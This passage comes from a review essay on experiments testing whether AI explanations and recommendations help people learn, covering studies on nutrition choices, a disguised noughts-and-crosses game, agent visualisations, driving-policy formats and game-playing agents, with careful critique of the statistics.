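$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Someone who goes from 50 to 75 percent has a change of 0.5. If the score falls, the researchers divide the loss by the first score instead.

Every experiment had two comparison conditions without AI. In one, people answered and learned only whether they were right. In the other, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. The AI condition was different each time:

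- In the first experiment (251 people), a simulated "Meal Assistant" recommended a meal and explained why before people chose.
- In the second (268 people), people chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
- In the third (221 people), they saw the explanation before choosing, but no recommendation.

| AI condition | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards, right-or-wrong feedback only |
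|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than right-or-wrong feedback (p = 0.0007). It worked about as well as the explanation people read after answering, which scored 0.320 in the same experiment. All the significant differences appeared again when the researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants.

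Gajos and Mamykina's explanation is that people have to think when nobody gives them the answer. Someone who reads that avocados are fatty still has to notice which meal contains avocado and draw the conclusion. With a recommendation, they can pick the suggested meal and skip the explanation. The idea came from research on navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as people who were shown the arrows, and they remembered more of the route.

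*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics that fits this account. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without a chatbot, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

The result of the second nutrition experiment is harder to explain. Its participants had to commit to an answer, so they had presumably thought about the question. They then read essentially the same explanation as people in the feedback condition, but scored 0.121 afterwards, compared with 0.354 in the feedback condition. One difference is that people given feedback found out for certain whether they were right, whereas those given the Meal Assistant's recommendation were told it was usually but not always correct. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people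 may take feedback more seriously than optional information, or may trust an AI less than a human expert. People may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation without working through the reasons.

The researchers inferred how hard people thought from how much they learned instead of measuring it. People may have learned more in the third experiment partly for the simpler reason that green arrows on the screen drew their attention to the explanation. In the other two experiments, the arrows pointed to the recommended answer.

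The three AI conditions were also tested in separate experiments with different people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. The repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers and had the same result, so the difference in recruitment is probably not the reason. The study took about six minutes and did not measure what people remembered the next day.

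People can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, then five more alone.

One group saw a recommendation with all the reasons for it. Another saw the recommendation next to a mistake people were likely to make. The researchers predicted this mistake with a model trained on other people's answers. In one example, a retired woman wants more muscle and flexibility. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility.

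| Help during the 14 questions | Correct with help | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with all the reasons | 58% | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |

The two kinds of explanation were almost equally good as assistance, but the contrast taught significantly more (p = 0.02). A researcher who looked only at scores with help would have seen no reason to prefer the contrast. The comparison with people who had no help is less secure, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 percent during the 14 questions only if they had AI help. This may have made the AI groups look somewhat better. The rule applied to both explanation groups, so it does not explain the difference between them.

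### Insight or compliance

A description can also state a general strategy instead of the answer to one case. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) distinguishes tutors, which train people to use a strategy later without help, from decision aids, which people see while they decide. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues built their decision aids from strategies that an algorithm had discovered.

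The algorithm treats planning as a series of choices about what to look up next. Each look-up carries a penalty, so the algorithm searches for a strategy that leads to good decisions without too many look-ups. Other programs then turn the strategy into a logical formula, the formula into ordered steps, and the steps into English, using a dictionary that the researchers write for each task.

In one task, people planned a road trip that ended in a city with an airport. They could look up hotel prices for $10 each. Hotels along the way cost between $30 and $45, but those in the airport cities cost between $20 and $380. The decision aid told people to check the most distant hotels first, and to stop once they had checked them all or found the lowest possible price. This is good advice because prices vary most on the last night.

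The other task was to choose the cheapest of three mortgages by uncovering up to three interest rates. The aid recommended starting with the long-term rates. There were three, so people who followed the advice could uncover them all and pick the lowest.

The researchers first tested whether people could follow such instructions. In an abstract clicking task, 21 people had a flowchart and 21 had step-by-step instructions for the same strategy. On average, 68.8 percent of clicks in the flowchart group matched the strategy, compared with 85.2 percent in the step-by-step group. The steps were easier to carry out than the flowchart, but people can carry out steps without knowing what they are for.

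In the main experiment, 55 people had the decision aids and 54 did not. People with the aid chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for those without it. They also averaged 276.3 points on the road trip, compared with 237.4. The advice was on the screen, in red, during every trial, so these improvements in decisions were again measured with help in view.

Becker and colleagues discuss two reasons why the aids may have worked. People may have tried the advice, seen why it made sense and used it for that reason (insight), or they may have followed instructions because they thought they were supposed to (compliance). The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between the two from their experiments.

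They consider blind obedience unlikely, because they presented the aid as advice. People did not always follow it. In the road trip, only 49.8 percent of clicks agreed with the recommended strategy, up from 27.9 percent without the aid. But someone who ignores half of the advice may still follow the other half without understanding it.

People who had just found a $20 airport hotel were much more likely to begin with distant hotels on the next trip. The success may have shown them the point of the advice, but they may also have been following it all along, since only people who look up airport hotels can find the $20 one.

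Becker and colleagues propose asking people why they followed the strategy and testing whether they know why it works. Removing the advice and changing the prices would also help. If prices now varied by hundreds of dollars among hotels along the way but by only $15 among airport hotels, someone who understood the strategy would start with the hotels along the way, while someone who had only memorised the instruction would still start at the airport.

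### Whether people read the explanation

People can't learn from an explanation they don't read. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Most also saw an explanation of the suggestion, as text, a bar chart or highlighted data.

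To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation. Of those who were shown it, 87 percent did not follow it, although all had passed an ordinary attention check. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the second decision in 44.8 percent of cases.

The 87 percent may not have ignored every explanation. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. It was also in the easiest task, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. People had little reason to read on when the AI agreed, and they took only about half as long over the second decision as when it disagreed.

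Accuracy among the 283 people in the analysis still rose from 65.5 percent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent after it. But the AI was right in about 73 percent of cases, so people could have improved as much by copying its suggestions without reading the explanations. Some explanations did change people's minds, including from right answers to wrong ones. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73.3 percent of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

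If people learn nothing from an explanation, it may be bad or they may have skipped it. Researchers can check whether people read it by recording reading times and asking a question that only a reader could answer. It also seems sensible to explain cases where the learner has just chosen differently from the system, because people spend longer on those. This may be partly why the contrast with a likely mistake worked in Buçinca and colleagues' study.

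A conversation might hold people's attention better than a fixed text. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed political issues with a language model. Participants answered the same knowledge questions before and after each conversation and rated how confident they were in their understanding. They could not use the model during the second test, so the scores measure what they retained, although the repeated questions make it hard to tell understanding from memory.

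People's confidence rose more when explanation made up a larger share of the model's replies (z = 4.58, where values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be chance). Their knowledge did not rise more with explanation; the relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant (z = −1.64).

The researchers also tested an indirect route, in which explanation affects how much people think, which in turn affects what they learn. They estimated thinking from people's word choice, such as how often they used words like "realize" and "understand". The estimated effect is negative (z = −2.25), meaning that more explanation went with less learning along this route, although the paper describes the route as the way rich explanations contribute to learning. Perhaps a model that explains a lot leaves people less to work out for themselves, as a recommendation did in the nutrition experiments.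 The effect would also be negative if explanation made people think more and those who thought more learned less, but this seems less plausible.

Longer conversations went with greater gains in knowledge mainly among people who used more of these reflective words or felt more able to understand politics. For others, length was not significantly related to gains. These results don't show causation, because the researchers did not control how much the model explained. People who were already confused may have asked for more explanation and learned less because of their confusion. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to either a model that explains at length or one that mostly asks questions.

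## When explanations make learners worse

Reading a true explanation can make people worse at a task. Suppose that in noughts and crosses X holds the top-left corner, O holds the top-middle square, and it is X's turn. X can win by taking the bottom-left corner. This makes a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty, so O has to block it. X then takes the centre, which makes a pair on each diagonal, and O can block only one.

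A correct explanation would be "Make one pair, so that after O's forced reply you can make two pairs while O has none." That is a lot to remember, and a beginner may retain only "make one pair". The bottom-right corner also makes one pair, but O's block in the centre gives O a pair that X must block. The game is then a draw with correct play. A beginner who had never read the explanation might have tried a few moves in their head and found the win.

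### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues looked for such losses in their 2020 study. They first ran three trials of ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. The explanations had no consistent effect in any trial. The researchers suspected that most adults already played too well to improve and that the pupils got more information than they could take in.

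They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares, and each way of winning corresponds to a line, but players can no longer see the lines.

The explanations came from a program that had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The researchers put its rules into English:

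- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make two pairs and leave the opponent with none.
- To win in three, make exactly one pair, in such a way that you can still win in two after the opponent's reply.

All participants learned what a pair is and played a practice game. They looked for the best move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then worked through nine training items, each with two possible moves. Everyone found out which move was right, but one group also saw text and pictures explaining why it worked and where the other move went wrong. Finally, both groups faced 15 more positions, rotated and flipped versions of the first 15.

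Ninety online workers took part. The main analysis covers the 58 whose scores on the first test were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. It excludes people who already played well and people who could not cope with the interface.

| Positions that can be won in | Result for people who read explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One move | No better than people who learned alone | – |
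| Two moves | Better than people who learned alone | 0.028 |
| Three moves | Worse after reading, from an equal start | 0.005 |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because the study tested three kinds of position, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect, at p = 0.005, meets that threshold. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether that p-value compares the readers with their own earlier scores or with the other group, although the abstract describes their performance as significantly worse than unaided learning.

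Other data from the study add little. Only two students who learned alone and seven who read explanations remained for the analysis. A separate group of 30 online workers described their strategies in writing. In the three-move positions they described, those who had read explanations had chosen correctly in 14 of 29 cases, and the others in 15 of 29. This shows no sign of harm, but the researchers had mostly asked about wrong or hesitant moves, so these counts are a poor measure of how well each group played.

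### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues conjecture that explanations help only inside a "cognitive window", where a rule is both small enough to learn and easy enough to use.

The first condition treats learning as a search through all the sets of rules that someone might consider. The largest search that a group of people $H$ can manage, when the machine has learned a program $P$, is

$$B(P,H) = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

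- $m$ is the number of templates for a rule. One template is "A is true if B and C are true."
- $j$ is the largest number of conditions in any template (two in this example).
- $p$ is the number of predicates, the building blocks that can fill a template, such as "make a move" or "count the pairs".
- $n$ is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can understand.

To write one rule, a learner picks one of $m$ templates and fills its conclusion and up to $j$ conditions, each with one of $p$ predicates. This gives $m\,p^{1+j}$ possible rules and $(m\,p^{1+j})^n$ possible sets of $n$ rules. For the students, the researchers use $m = 4$, $j = 2$, $p = 2$ and $n = 4$, which gives $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ possible rules and $32^4$, or about a million, possible sets of four. Under the conjecture, explaining a program will do harm if the program belongs to a larger space than $B$. The full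 strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, which gives $32^7$, or about 34 billion, possible sets.

These large numbers make the condition look more precise than it is. Since $m$, $p$ and $j$ are the same on both sides of the comparison, the condition depends only on whether seven is more than four.

The second condition concerns the effort of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind. A variable costs 1, a mark on the board costs 1, and a statement costs 1 plus the cost of everything in it. A board therefore costs 10, for nine squares and the board itself. One of their examples is the cost of finding a single legal move:

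| What the player keeps in mind | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The question of which position can follow this one | "move" (1), the board (10), the unknown result (1) | 12 |
| The answer | "move" (1), the old board (10), the new board (10) | 21 |
| The fact that the search succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

The researchers compare the total effort of using an explained rule, $Cog$, with the effort of solving the problem directly, $CogP$. A direct solution uses as little background knowledge as possible, here only how to move and how to recognise a win. If $Cog \geq CogP$, the conjecture predicts no benefit.

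For one-move wins, the explained rule is the direct solution, so using it takes the same work and reading it should not help. The rules for longer wins take less work than solving directly, because players can count pairs instead of working through the possible replies. The two-move rule meets both conditions, while the three-move rule takes little enough work to use but is too long to learn. These predictions match the experiment's three results.

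However, the calculation treats counting pairs as a single step. A real player has to check eight lines, and in the Island Game those lines are hidden among islands and resources. The explained rules may therefore save people less effort than the totals suggest.

### Evidence for the window

The experiment supports the modest claim that explanations from the same source, in the same style, can help with one kind of position and harm with another. It is much weaker evidence for the window, because the researchers estimated $n$ from what participants wrote in the same study. Online workers' descriptions of the three-move strategy rarely covered more than one of its conditions about pairs, and students' descriptions rarely covered more than two. The researchers inferred limits of two rules for the workers and four for the students, and noted that the harmful explanation exceeded both. A real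 test would set the limit first and then predict which explanations will do harm. People may also be able to use more rules than they can write down.

The three kinds of position also differ in more than the number of rules. Three-move wins are harder to find, require more planning and need longer explanations. Almost any theory that predicts harder tasks are harder to explain would fit three data points. An experiment that kept the positions the same and varied only the length of the explanation would be more informative.

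The 2025 experiment on circuit faults comes closer to this. Ai and colleagues gave some people brief explanations written by experts and others longer ones generated by language models. Overall, explanations made no significant difference. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given brief explanations scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who learned alone (p = 0.046), while those given long ones did no better than those who learned alone (p = 0.75).

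This fits the window if the long explanations were too complex. But the researchers examined these subgroups after finding no overall effect, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They report no similar benefit for the 88 people who started less well. Even the brief version may have been too much for them, but the theory explains nothing if its limit can be moved to fit each result. The long explanations also did no measurable harm.

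If length is the problem, teaching a strategy in parts should help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without a programming background to put objects in order of weight using a balance scale. Some learned to merge two ordered rows into one before learning to sort a whole set, while others learned sorting first. People who learned merging first sorted better, and some participants rediscovered efficient methods that sort small groups and then combine them. This is consistent with a limit on how much people can learn at once, but also with the ordinary advice to teach easy things first, which doesn't depend on a formula.

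### One agent, four displays

The Island Game explanations were short texts about a small game. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the experiment in which 124 people watched an agent choose targets. In that experiment, the explanations were diagrams, and people had to learn about the agent itself.

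The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants and had to attack one object in each round. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when its friends suffered. Participants were university students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The researchers assigned them to four groups:

- The control group (31 people) saw only the game and what the agent did.
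- The maps group (31) also saw saliency maps, which show what the agent is sensitive to. The researchers altered one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. Objects that changed them more appear brighter.
- The bars group (32) saw reward bars instead. These divide the score the agent expects from each target into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. The agent attacks the target whose bars add up to the most.
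- The combined group (30) saw both.

People gave a reason for each of their 14 predictions. Because they saw each explanation only after predicting, the predictions measured what they had learned from earlier rounds.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, call each participant's final description of the agent a "rulebook". The researchers scored it against the ideas they most wanted people to learn:

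| Idea in the rulebook | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |

A rulebook gained 5 or 10 extra points for each subtler observation and lost up to 15 for each mistake. For example, it lost 15 for claiming that the agent tried to preserve itself. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the rulebooks and agreed about 90 percent of the time. One of them then scored the rest. Changing the sizes of the bonuses and deductions made little difference to the comparison between groups.

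Only the combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Each display may have helped separately, so this doesn't prove that people need both. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), and there was weaker evidence of the same for maps (p = 0.086).

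The two groups with bars also reported more mental demand than the maps group, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). Mental demand is one of six scales on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Anderson and colleagues added the extra time people spent on maps alone and on bars alone to the control group's time. The combined group took longer than this total at every decision and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

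The combined group could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the maps group had one. The combined group may have needed more time because it had more maps to read, rather than because the two displays interfered with each other.

A high rating for mental demand isn't necessarily bad. Psychologists distinguish the effort a problem itself requires, the effort of learning from an explanation, and wasted effort, such as hunting for the relevant part of a display. Only wasted effort is clearly undesirable, and the questionnaire does not separate the three kinds. People who saw bars reported more demand and also wrote better rulebooks, so some of their effort was probably useful.

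### Good rulebooks and bad predictions

The combined group had the best rulebooks, but at decisions 6, 9 and 11 it predicted least accurately of the four groups, while the control group predicted most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information.

Chance could plausibly explain this pattern. If all four groups were equally good, one particular group would come last and another particular group first in about one decision out of 12. Over 14 independent decisions, the probability of this happening at least three times is about 10 percent. The researchers also noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the combined group did best on some other decisions. So it isn't clear that the combined display made anyone worse at predicting.

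A person can write a good rulebook and still predict badly by applying the better general rule to an exception, as one member of the combined group did at decision 6. This participant reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points) and chose the wrong target. A member of the control group expected an attack on the enemy with the lowest health and was right. Yet under the scoring scheme, a rulebook earns 12.5 points for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets and loses 5 for saying that it picks weak ones.

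A rulebook can therefore fit most of the agent's choices and still give the wrong prediction for the next one. Learners also need to weigh several true tendencies against each other. Someone may know that the agent tends to attack large targets and healthy targets, but not know which target it will attack when the largest is nearly destroyed.

People can also earn points by describing the display. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars, which show expected points and their total. Each participant earned 25 points for this idea. With 62 people in each group, that alone put the group with bars about 10 points ahead on average. The group's total lead was probably about 14 points, if scores varied as much as in the comparison with the control group. Knowing that the agent maximises points is real knowledge, but it doesn't help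 people much with predictions unless they can also estimate the points for each target.

Sometimes the bars did teach people something they could use. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless no other enemy was present, even when a tank was attacking a friendly city, which surprised most people. In all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, the two groups with bars predicted more accurately than the two without. All eight people who noticed that the agent gave irrationally high weight to avoiding damage to its friends in future rounds had seen the bars.

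Dodge and colleagues later suggested that another reason for the uneven results was that the agent had no coherent model of its own for people to learn. It had learned to estimate the value of each action but not to predict what would happen next. This led the team to build the tree-searching agent for Tug of War. The idea is plausible, but it can't explain why rulebooks and predictions differed between groups, since all four groups watched the same agent.

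### Overload, distraction or displacement

Explanations could harm learners in at least three ways. Learners may receive more information than they can process (overload), pay attention to features that don't matter (distraction), or stop using reasoning that would have worked (displacement).

Overload could explain the results for three-move positions in the Island Game and the combined group's time problems. One member of that group complained, "It was confusing all around to figure out the main factor". But the group also wrote the best rulebooks and was the most accurate at decisions 10 and 12, which were among the hardest, although even there it did no better than guessing. People who could not process the displays should not have outperformed the other groups in these ways. If overload occurred, it probably affected some people or decisions far more than others.

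There is less evidence for distraction. The Island Game explanations contained only what a player needed to win, so irrelevant features can't have caused the harm there. In the curling experiment, uninformative features did not measurably lower the Max group's scores. The maps group in Anderson and colleagues' study saw which objects affected the agent's estimates but not why, and it was the most accurate group at five of the 14 decisions.

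Displacement is easier to observe, because participants gave a reason for each prediction. The control group referred to the current state of the game in an average of 11.6 of 14 reasons. The bars group averaged 9.1, significantly lower than the other groups. More than three times per person, compared with once in the maps group, people with bars tried to guess what the next explanation would look like instead of studying the board.

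This habit did not clearly make their predictions worse. The combined group, which came last at decisions 6, 9 and 11, still referred to the game 10.4 times on average, which was not significantly different from the control and maps groups. The explanations most plausibly did harm at decision 10, where all 32 people in the bars group were wrong. Random guessing among four targets would do that about once in 10,000 attempts, so they must have shared a mistaken idea. One of them considered the health of the enemy forts but not that of the agent's own tank, which may have been what mattered. However, every group scored below 25 percent at this decision, so the bars may only have reinforced a mistake that most people would have made anyway.

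In the Island Game, overload and displacement may combine. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to partial knowledge. Readers can't remember the whole rule, so they use the part they remember instead of looking ahead. Someone who forgot the entire explanation would do better, because they would have to look ahead.

The players' wrong moves could show whether this is what happened. If readers were following a fragment such as "make one pair", their wrong moves in three-move positions should make exactly one pair more often than those of people who learned alone. If they were only confused, their mistakes should be more scattered. Another test would leave the rule on the screen while people play. If readers still did worse, forgetting could not be the cause, and the problem would have to lie in applying the rule. This test needs a new experiment, but the first may need only a new analysis,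 because Ai and colleagues offer their raw data on request.

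## Explanations people like and explanations people learn from

A researcher who only asks for opinions would probably miss harm of this kind, because people can like an explanation that makes them worse. "Explanation quality" can mean three things:

- Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the system. Researchers can measure it without any readers, for example by checking a text against the search tree.
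- Ratings are readers' opinions. Readers usually mark how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this explanation", on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Effect is the change in what readers can do, such as predicting the next move or playing better.

A complete printout of a search tree has perfect fidelity, but few people would like it or learn from it. A friendly paragraph that praises every move might get high ratings but teach nothing. A coach's tip can improve someone's play without describing the program's search.

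*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw explanations that were correct to different degrees, predicted an AI's decisions, and rated the explanations. As correctness fell, predictions got much worse, but ratings fell only a little. The five rating questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy, so no single question accounted for more than about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy.

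An explanation can also work without getting higher ratings. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebos, which look like explanations but add nothing useful, and with no explanation. The actionable explanations significantly improved performance, but opinions in the final survey did not differ significantly among the three conditions. In a related study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), most placebos restated facts from the instructions.

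### One driving policy in four formats

If two explanations contain exactly the same information, any difference in their ratings or effects must come from the presentation. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's whole strategy was a small decision tree, in which three yes-or-no questions led to each action. The researchers recruited 231 people online and showed each of them the strategy in one of four formats:

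- the decision tree as a diagram
- basic text, a paragraph that a template produced from the tree
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and predicted the car's next actions in each, choosing from five options and stating how confident they were. They answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. Finally, they filled in a survey on usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and whether they would use such an agent.

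The main score combines correctness with confidence:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, $c$ is confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $b$ and $a$ stand for before and after the explanation. Someone who starts with one right answer and three wrong ones, with confidence 0.6 on every answer, has a sum of $0.6 \times (1-3) = -1.2$ before the explanation. If they get three right afterward at confidence 0.8, their new sum is $0.8 \times (3-1) = 1.6$, and their score is 2.8. A person can also gain points by becoming more confident without changing any answer. With three right answers both times, raising confidence from 0.4 to 1 adds 1.2 points.

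The count of right answers avoids this problem. People with the tree answered about 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the modified text, and 1.14 more than people with the basic text. On the combined score, which runs from −8 to 8, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher than people with the modified text.

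Yet participants rated the modified text as more useful than either the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance. The evidence for this trade-off is clearer for the program than for the tree. People predicted better with the program than with the modified text, but they also found the program harder to use and were less inclined to use it. The tree was rated significantly lower than the modified text only on usefulness. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the formats.

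The mismatch may arise partly because reading and predicting are different tasks. Indented sentences are pleasant to read from start to finish, but to predict the car's next action, a person needs only the few conditions that apply in that clip. A diagram lets them follow one path and ignore the rest.

The survey asked about the "explainable agent", not just its explanation, with statements such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance." The study also varied the opening video, which ended with the car either crossing a finish line or crashing, although the same strategy produced both videos. People who saw the successful ending had a significantly better attitude towards the agent, but their prediction scores were not significantly different. People's opinions may therefore partly reflect how well they saw the car drive.

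Computing experience also mattered, but the size of its effect is easy to misread because two accounts of the same experiment describe it differently. The earlier one, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), reported that people with little computing experience predicted significantly better from the modified text than from the tree. The journal version gives the same estimate, 2.16 points, but describes it as an improvement in "relative" scores.

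The later wording seems safer. Only 46 of the 231 participants had any computing experience, so the tree could hardly have done better overall if it had done clearly worse among the other 185. The 2.16 points may instead be the amount by which inexperience reduces the tree's lead. In that case, the tree's lead would shrink from about 2.5 points to 0.4, and the program's lead of 1.4 would disappear. People who can't program would then gain little from the diagram and might prefer the text.

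People could see the explanation while making all of these predictions, so the diagram may be the best format for looking up an action but not for remembering the strategy.

### Naming Ms. Pac-Man's goal

People may also misjudge how much an explanation has told them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to say which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

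Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- Similar situation: a video of what the agent did from a similar position during its training.
- Future rewards: a text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- Next action: a sentence describing what the agent will do next.
- Saliency map: an image that highlights what most influences the next action.

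People said how confident they were after each answer. After each set of four answers, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
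| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The two middle columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers. With the three weaker explanations, people were confident about half the time, but only 29 percent of their confident answers were right. The sentence about the next action made people feel almost as well informed as the video did, but their answers were little better than guesses. The chart of future rewards had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

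The chart's accuracy came mostly from one goal. People who saw the chart identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, and the other three agents about 30 percent of the time. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from a minus sign. Similarly, people who saw the next-action sentence identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5 percent of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers. They may have expected any sensible agent to try to stay alive.

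People with saliency maps did worse, and more systematically. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks may disagree about which features matter for a goal. A person who sees a highlighted dot may conclude that the agent wants to eat it, when the highlight shows only that the dot affects the agent's choice.

Only the video gave accuracy above chance for all four goals, ranging from 40.5 percent for eating dots to 69.3 percent for eating energy pills and ghosts. It is also the explanation closest to simply showing the agent play. A group that watched ordinary footage of the same length might have done just as well, but the study did not include such a group.

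Towers and colleagues found that people's accuracy was only weakly related to their confidence and not related to how easy or clear they found an explanation. They conclude that researchers should not use self-reports to judge whether people can act on an explanation. This is sound advice, but these results support it less strongly than they seem to. Luck has a large effect on a score based on four questions. Judging by the spread of scores for the video, even if people had known exactly how well they understood it, their ratings would have correlated with their scores at only about 0.6. With the saliency maps, people were mostly guessing, so they had hardly any understanding for their ratings to reflect.

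The averages for accuracy and felt understanding are more reliable, because they combine 400 answers and 100 ratings for each kind of explanation. The explanation with the highest average rating also led to the highest accuracy, but the ratings would have misled a developer who had to choose among the other three.

### Tree search explained and rated

Most researchers who generate explanations of tree search have not tested what readers can do after reading them. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, used a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks. Removing a group of $n$ blocks earns $(n-2)^2$ points, so players score more by building large groups first. Their program explains a recommended move by filling in templates with search statistics, board features, or both. It takes this information from the position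 after the move alone, from a comparison with other moves, or from the sequence of moves expected to follow, so there are nine types of explanation.

Some of these explanations contain far more that a learner can use than others. For the same move, one type gives the move's maximum score, 1,481, which is the highest of any move, and the number of times the search evaluated it, 3,307,849. Another shows that this move and the two after it remove a group of 40 blocks, which alone earns 1,444 points. A beginner could learn from the second type that it is worth joining blocks first.

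Twenty-two people, mostly AI experts who were new to SameGame, rated how understandable and useful each of nine types of explanation was. Explanations based on board features averaged 3.79 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.47 for those based on statistics. But each type appeared with a different board position, which may have affected the ratings. Participants didn't have to choose any moves, so the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations would improve a player's score.

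Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a move the program had rejected. People rated it 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and four of the nine honest types scored lower on usefulness. With only 22 people, some of those gaps could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the long text seemed complete and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense. Asking people which move they would play would have shown whether anyone had noticed.

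An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, explain how a program assigns passengers to vehicles. A dispatcher picks a question from a template, and the system turns it into a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about possible futures. For example, "Will the passenger be picked up on time?" becomes

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \leq t_p + t_a)$$

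where $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated time, $t_p$ the requested pick-up time and $t_a$ the allowed delay. $A$ means "on every path" and $G$ means "at every step". The system checks the formula at each position in the search tree, counts the violations and reports them in ordinary sentences. If a question concerns a vehicle that the search barely considered, it searches that branch further before it answers.

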